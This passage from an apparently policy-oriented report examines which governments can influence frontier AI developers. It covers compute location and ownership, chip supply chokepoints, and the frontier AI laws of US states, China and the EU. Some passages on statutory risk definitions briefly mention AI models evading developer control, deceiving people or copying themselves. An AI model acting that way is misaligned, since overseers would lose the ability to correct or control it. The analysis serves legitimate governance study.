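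The American shares by location and by owner look almost the same, but they cover different chips. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and American by owner. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, by investment value. If the same proportion held for the 18% of compute outside both the United States and China, American companies would operate about half of it, leaving about 9% of the world's compute for everyone else. The true figure could be quite different, because investment is a poor substitute for a count of chips and many of the projects were only plans.

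Nscale, a British company, is building a data centre in Narvik, Norway. The site adds to Norway's share of computing power when counted by location and to Britain's when counted by owner, but its customer, OpenAI, is based in neither country.

In 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Its chips would count as Emirati by location, but American companies would run them day to day. The Gulf states also invest in AI abroad, which might give them some influence as shareholders, though that influence is vulnerable. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow the building of data centres.

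Chinese companies can rent compute outside China, so a Chinese developer might train a model on chips that an American cloud company owns in Malaysia. Malaysia could close the data center, the United States could order the cloud company to end the contract, and China could give orders to the developer. All three governments would have some power over the training run, but only China would have authority over the developer's staff and its other models.

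Ownership of compute is also a poor guide to who trains frontier models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A developer can even rent from a rival. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. A country could therefore have a sizeable share of the world's compute without hosting any of the chips that a leading developer needs.

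### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has the clearest claim to be a second host government, but its developers have far less compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest by computing capacity, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They began with satellite images of Horinger, using the number, type and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Steam above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100.

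Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the interval runs from about 3% to 12% if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right.

The Huawei Horinger site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site 170 megawatts for computing, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2 about 946. Huawei's chips do much less work per watt, partly because export controls keep the company from using the best manufacturing processes.

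Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has, because Chinese developers may use many smaller data centres. Cottier and Bye also think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The data centres that Epoch tracks worldwide held only about 27% of AI compute in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Chip production is better evidence of a national gap. Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026).

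This shortage gives the Chinese government a reason to direct chips towards the developers it favours. It also makes those developers more dependent on foreign suppliers, and therefore on foreign governments.

### Suppliers of chips and materials

Chipmaking involves many companies, but a few dominate the most difficult stages. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. Packaging joins this memory to the processor.

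| Stage | Leading firms | Countries | Share or other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's by computing power |
| Advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Large majority of the most advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 |
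| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips |
| Key materials | Chinese rare-earth producers | China | About 90% of the rare earths needed for chips |

The memory comparison comes from Epoch AI, which expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. It doesn't expect Huawei to catch up, because Nvidia is also getting more computing power from each unit of memory.

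In 2024, Belfield compared this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control had between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies, which is still consistent with the table. A government that wants to use a chokepoint has fewer other governments to persuade when there are fewer suppliers.

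The stage with the fewest suppliers isn't always the one that limits production. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A cut in memory exports would therefore have reduced chip output quickly. A ban on new lithography machines would have taken longer to reduce it because chipmakers could have kept using the machines they had.

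Shares can also mislead when they cover only part of what a chipmaker buys. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) gives China's share of rare earths as 90%, but also reports that slightly more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. Both figures can be right, since a factory may spend little on a rare earth and still be unable to work without it. Neither figure shows whether that is the case or whether the factory has large stocks and another supplier.

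Governments may overlook some of their own positions in the AI supply chain, so a country could hold a valuable one that its AI ministry has no plan to use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divided the supply chain into 137 elements and compared them with 117 policy and regulatory documents. The documents tended to mention familiar elements, such as language models and investment, and to leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware.

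### Customers

Public figures don't show how much profit a developer would lose by leaving a market, but total revenue at least shows which developers have the most to lose. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A threat to block sales therefore puts more pressure on the American companies, although a Chinese developer with little revenue may depend heavily on one foreign market.

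User numbers and sales figures can give very different impressions of where a developer's customers are. A country may have millions of people who use a chatbot for free but few businesses that pay for it. Blocking the service there would anger many voters and might even save the developer money. Sales figures can also be misleading about location. A developer can bill a German bank through an Irish subsidiary and answer its requests from a data centre in Virginia. The revenue may then appear under Ireland, even though the German government supervises the bank.

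Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU makes up at least 15% of the global AI market, which is much broader than frontier models. If a developer earned 15% of its revenue in the EU and its revenue was tripling every year, growth elsewhere would replace the revenue it lost by leaving in less than two months. Its revenue would still be 15% lower than if it had stayed, and its competitors might use the European revenue to catch up.

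A developer loses less money by leaving a market when chips are scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A developer with too few servers could leave Europe, use its European capacity for customers elsewhere, and lose only the difference in what they pay. If growth slowed and servers stood idle, the European market would be worth far more to it.

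From July to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. A developer with bills that large needs its customers to keep paying, so the EU may have more leverage over an AI company in financial trouble than over one that can't keep up with demand, even if the EU's share of sales is the same in both cases.

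### How long concentration lasts

A few companies may keep producing the most capable models for years, but other developers soon match any particular capability. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

If the US government ordered an American developer to withdraw a model because it was too good at breaking into computer systems, the order could take effect within hours. But if the lag between leading models and downloadable ones stayed the same, anyone with enough compute could download a model with similar skills about half a year after the original appeared. The order would still give software companies time to fix weaknesses, which may be reason enough to issue it.

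The lag could be longer or shorter for other capabilities, such as designing pathogens. The measurement also starts too late if developers keep their best models private for months. Withdrawing a leading model might slow its open-weight competitors if they have been learning from its answers. The Chinese government could lengthen the lag more directly by telling Z.ai not to publish its weights. In this example, China might have more control than the United States over how long the American order remained useful.

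Falling costs weaken controls on compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Elsewhere, it gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for the cost of running language models, depending on the level of performance. At the 13-fold rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The cost would fall by about three quarters in the six or seven months that open-weight models take to catch up.

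These costs are for running an existing model. Training a new leading model is getting more expensive, and serving one to hundreds of millions of people still takes very large data centres. Governments with authority over those data centres can expect to keep some control over the newest models and the most popular services. They will find it much harder to stop a small group from running last year's model on a few rented chips, and this applies to the United States as much as to Norway.

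The speed of decline also affects when governments should use a chokepoint. If Taiwan or the Netherlands wanted to influence how developers test a dangerous new capability, it would have to act before the first models with that capability were finished. Withholding chips two years later might slow the next generation of models, but by then the original capability would be cheap and widely available.

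### Assets that governments cannot easily use

Liu and Turobov distinguish between what a country's companies do anywhere in the world and what happens on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

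Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is more optimistic about ownership, arguing that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. Ownership could plausibly protect Europe against a cutoff, since Europeans could run other models on their own chips. But it wouldn't let them tell OpenAI how to test its next model unless OpenAI rented those chips and couldn't get computing power elsewhere.

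A government also needs to know who is using an asset and be able to interrupt that user's access without harming others too much. A cloud data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as a developer. TSMC's packaging lines serve many of the world's chip designers, so Taiwan would have to delay one developer's chips without stopping everyone else's. That is difficult when the developer rents its compute from a cloud company that buys chips for thousands of customers.

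Even in the United States, almost all computing power is privately owned. US inspectors and courts can reach the chips in Tennessee and Texas, but an official can stop a training run there only if a law permits it.

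## What the law reaches in the United States and China, where the developers are based

No American statute gives officials a general power to approve or block frontier models. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the most detailed duties on American developers come from California, New York and Illinois. China has no comprehensive AI law either, but companies there must put chatbots and similar services through a security assessment before the public can use them.

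### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted close copies. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

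A large developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company tests for such abilities, protects the weights from theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

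The developer must also follow its own framework. If a company promised to have outsiders test every model for knowledge of biological weapons, and then released one without the test, California's attorney general could sue. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

By the day it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The laws set no waiting period, so officials may first read the summary when the model is already on sale. Officials learn somewhat more about models that developers use only internally. Every three months, or on another schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use.

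| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
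| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Express power to block a release | None | None | None |

The audit is the main addition in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

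The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly covers the developer's owners, offices and contacts. The rule is less strict than it looks, because the office that receives the statements cannot refuse one on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

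Even the larger fines are small. A $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales would have to report a serious incident, though none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut the fines and dropped the prohibition, but it lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements without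 a new statute.

An attorney general might still try to stop a release under another law, because all three acts leave existing legal remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the attorney general ask a court to halt an unlawful business practice. A judge could plausibly use that law to order a developer to publish a missing report. Ordering the developer to withdraw a model would be a much bigger step, and the developer would argue that the legislature chose fines as the remedy.

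### Why a state can bind companies based elsewhere

California can regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they are based there. New York and Illinois instead base their authority on developers selling in the state. Any company whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states falls under that state's law, and that includes practically every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

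Courts read the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states, as forbidding states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. But a state law can have large effects outside the state and still survive. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of that pork comes from other states. The frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, which should help the states defend them against a Commerce Clause challenge.

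The states can also enforce their laws against the big American companies, which have offices, customers and bank accounts across the country. Enforcing them against a Chinese developer would be harder. Suppose one earned $600 million a year and published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Anyone in Chicago could download the model, and the Illinois law would appear to apply. But if the company had no American property and little American revenue, it could ignore a $1 million fine.

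The three states have limited the cost of complying by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds in each state. A developer can satisfy all three states with one framework, and because it must be on a public website, people in Norway or Brazil can read it too. This is a limited kind of Brussels effect, because it spreads information about a model without changing the model.

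### The federal attempt to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state AI laws with a lighter national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress that overrides the law (known as preemption) or a court ruling that it is invalid. The order therefore directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked officials to draft a preemption bill.

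The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force. That list was due on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order itself singled out only Colorado's law, which requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to invalidate Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this appears to be the first time the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued in a statement that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended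 differences between races and sexes while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal court then paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination. Two of xAI's other arguments are more relevant. In Colorado, the company also claimed that the state was regulating businesses outside its borders and burdening interstate commerce, and it could make the same claim against all three frontier laws. In California, xAI sued over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The district court refused to suspend that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. If the appeals court decided that a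 state cannot force a developer to publish facts about its models, much of SB 53 would be at risk of being struck down.

xAI also lost the first round in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026. The judge refused that request, and on 4 September refused a longer-lasting injunction too. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the September ruling mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day. Because the ruling turned largely on timing, it is weak evidence about how a court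 would treat a frontier law that a developer challenged promptly.

Congress could settle the dispute much faster than the courts. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), federal requirements would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois on the same subject. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

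In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and independent assessments. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would cover companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, and it would cover well-funded start-ups that the state fines don't reach. The bill went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

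Senate negotiators want to go further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. States would lose their power to demand documents, but the federal government would gain the power to block unsafe models, which no state has. A bill that overrode state laws without adding such a power would leave developers with fewer legal duties than they have now, unless its reporting rules were at least as strict as those it replaced.

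By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois allows a similar substitution only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

### What federal officials can require

Federal officials could briefly demand information about large training runs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

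The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a flurry of activity that includes Trump's own order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Thirty days may be enough time for officials to test whether the model can break into important software and to warn the companies that maintain it. But a developer can decline, or offer access only a few days ahead, and the order gives officials no power to postpone the release if they find something alarming.

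Developers still have reasons to take part. The federal government is a large customer, and a company that refuses may fear stricter rules later. The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company wants the government's business or goodwill. To compel a delay, however, officials have to find authority in a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as export control law or the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices. In June 2026, officials issued a suspension order to Anthropic without a frontier AI statute.

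Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stricter regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

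Much of this would apply before a model has any customers. The state laws let officials learn something about internal use but not restrict it, and the June order covers only the weeks before release. If developers increasingly use AI to build AI, a rule that starts at release will not cover some of the most important decisions. The proposed wait is meant to address this problem.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. This objection has some merit against mandatory testing and resident evaluators, whose fixed costs weigh most on the smallest company covered, and against a power to block training, which an official friendly to the incumbents could abuse. It applies less well to the waiting period, because the company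 with the strongest model would lose the most while its rivals could use the time to catch up. Congress could reduce the problem of fixed costs by covering only the biggest spenders, as the FRONTIER Act would. But an American statute could not make Chinese developers wait too.

### China's checks on public services

China regulates frontier developers mainly through the services they offer. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. These apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any popular chatbot, must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file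 details of its algorithm with the CAC.

The rules differ on when these duties apply. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, give a provider ten working days after launch to file its algorithm. Rules from 2018 require a provider to submit its security assessment before a service goes online. In practice, the CAC requires generative AI providers to complete the whole process before launch. The provider assesses its own model and submits the results to a provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the application to the national regulator. A company that builds an app on a model already on file completes a simpler registration. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services.

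A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard the following year, sets out what a company has to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer. The document urges companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers.

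China's rules apply to the service, but they also let officials make a developer change the underlying model. The *Interim Measures* require lawful sources of training data and rules for the people who label it. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or if the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service, which would shut the developer out of its home market.

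China's labelling rules apply once a model is in use. Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels to AI-generated content that might mislead people and hidden labels to each file's metadata. Social media platforms must check uploads for these labels, and app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate such content. A company can comply by adding software around the model, so the rules have little effect on training.

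China's data laws carry much larger penalties. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its previous year's turnover for a serious violation. For a company with $2 billion in turnover, 5% would be $100 million, or 100 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Regulators can also suspend the business. But the law concerns the handling of personal information, so a developer might comply with it and still train a model that can design a pathogen.

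### Research and internal use in China

The *Interim Measures* exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and give it to its own engineers without a filing. The exemption also makes it unclear whether a company must file before publishing model weights for users abroad. The Chinese government might instead rely on export control law, or simply tell the company not to publish.

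Other laws still apply inside the laboratory. The data laws cover personal information in a training set even if the model is never released to the public. Since December 2023, national research ethics rules have also required outside experts to review some projects that an institution's own ethics committee has approved. These include research on algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking, and on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. A strict official could apply those categories to many frontier models, but they were not written to create a general power to approve training runs.

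China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). "Whole life cycle" suggests that the standards would cover training and perhaps internal use, which would close the largest gap in the present rules. Their effect would depend heavily on their legal form, since some Chinese national standards are mandatory and others only recommended. A statute from the National People's Congress could set heavy fines, whereas agency rules such as the *Interim Measures* can set only small ones and must rely on existing laws for larger penalties.

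### Who can stop a release

| Stage | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No approval needed, though New York and Illinois require registration for work in the state | No frontier AI statute | No general approval; data laws, and ethics review of some research |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries | No frontier AI statute | Exempt from the generative AI rules |
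| Public release | Report on or before release day | Voluntary access up to 30 days before | Security assessment and filing before launch |
| After release | Incident reports and fines | Laws written for other purposes | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

Only China has a standing legal procedure that lets officials keep a general-purpose chatbot off the country's market before anyone has used it. The three American states can punish a company for hiding or misdescribing a danger, but they cannot fine it under these laws if it describes the danger honestly and its framework allows the release.

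The difference between a legal requirement and informal pressure also matters more in the United States than in China. An American developer asked to delay a model can ask which statute requires it to comply, and can sue the government, as xAI has done with several states. A Chinese company can in principle sue an agency too, but the courts answer to the same Communist Party as the agency. Regulators can also summon the company's executives, and it will need their approval for its next product, so it would probably comply with an informal request even if the published rules didn't cover it.

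China's legal powers are therefore a poor guide to how far it can control developers, but they show what its regulators routinely examine. A model could pass the CAC's tests by refusing political questions and still be very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. A model that failed the tests could still be used inside the company that built it. An American developer could likewise keep using a model internally that it considered too dangerous to sell, if it followed its own framework and sent the states the required summaries.

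## What the law reaches in the EU and other places without a frontier developer

The European Union has no frontier developer, but its AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that build the models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and in a serious case it can make a developer take a model off the European market. South Korea has a similar law with far smaller penalties. Most other governments outside the United States and China have written rules for the banks, platforms and public agencies that use AI, and those rules affect developers only through their customers.

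### How the AI Act binds companies based abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company has its headquarters or where it trained the model. A company with no establishment in the EU must normally appoint a representative there to deal with officials.

The Act requires every provider, its term for these companies, to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, according to the law firm WSGR. Providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, but this exemption matters less every month because developers replace their models so often.

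Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the dangers the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers must test their models for such dangers, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against intruders.

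The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider has to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so officials may hear of it before customers do. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is an exception, for example because it performs far worse than its training compute would suggest. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits a regulator that can't see inside the company. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

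Because the threshold is now so low, companies well behind the leaders also have to comply or argue that they should be exempt, and each of them adds to the Commission's work. Yet the Act does little to regulate a very capable model that an American developer uses only internally, because the developer has not placed it on the EU market.

### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It includes "human uplift" tests, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Schwab and colleagues found only one other document, from Britain, that mentions such tests in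 the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it has the same statutory duties under the Act as Google and must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not guarantee compliance either. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity across the EU, but the 2026 amendments to the Act removed it.

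In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to signatories, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This is a modest incentive, and it evidently wasn't enough to persuade Meta to sign.

The signatures are some evidence that developers take EU law seriously. Canada also has a voluntary AI code, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Unlike the Canadian code, the EU code is backed by a statute and large fines. But the EU is also a much bigger market, and companies may have signed its code because it required little that they weren't already doing, so the signatures alone don't show whether developers changed their tests.

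### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

Suppose an American developer releases a model in Europe, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, suspects that the developer skipped its tests for biological weapons. The Office would probably talk to the developer first. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice, and it may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

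Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office's formal powers escalate. First, the Office can require the developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. If the developer refuses, or sends something incomplete or misleading, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

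If the documents are not enough, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model. It can also do so after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on systemic risks, and it can appoint some of those experts to do the work. The developer must give them access to the model, including its source code if necessary. In this example, they could run the missing biological tests themselves.

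The Office can then take corrective measures, requiring the developer to meet its legal duties or reduce a particular risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Before taking any of these measures, the Office may open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter, as EU competition authorities often do in cases with large companies. In this case, the developer might promise to run the tests before each new release and to block certain requests in the meantime.

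The last power is to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, several thousand times the $1 million that California can demand for a violation of SB 53. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a national regulator as it does under the EU's data protection law, where cases piled up in Ireland.

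The fine is a weaker threat to a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's. Having to withdraw its models from the EU market is usually the bigger threat. A developer that earns 15% of its revenue in the EU would pay at most a fifth of its annual EU revenue in a fine, but would lose all of it if it had to withdraw.

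These powers are greater than those of any other government without a frontier developer, and on paper they meet the definition of direct leverage. They are still weaker than a host government's. A European withdrawal order would leave the model on sale in America and Asia, and the developer could keep using it to build the next one. If ordered to reduce a risk, the developer could comply by adding a filter only for European users. A Chinese developer with no property or paying customers in Europe might not pay a fine.

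### What the Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. It postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar systems inside regulated products, such as machinery, have until August 2028. It kept the original dates for general-purpose models, so the EU is now enforcing its rules on the companies that build models well before most of its rules on the companies that use them.

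The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. It set 2 December 2026 as the start date for a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

It also moved work to Brussels. The Commission's proposal, as Christoph described it in May, gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI within very large online platforms. ChatGPT would fall into the first group, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models. Under the adopted text, some providers now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office rather than through national authorities. This lets a single regulator examine the model and the product together, which makes sense when a fault could lie in either, but it gives a small office much more work.

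### Staff and expertise in the AI Office

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. If both teams worked only on the eleven or so leading American and Chinese developers, they would have between six and seven people per developer. But they also have other work, because the Act covers many smaller providers and the Office has to write rules and guidance.

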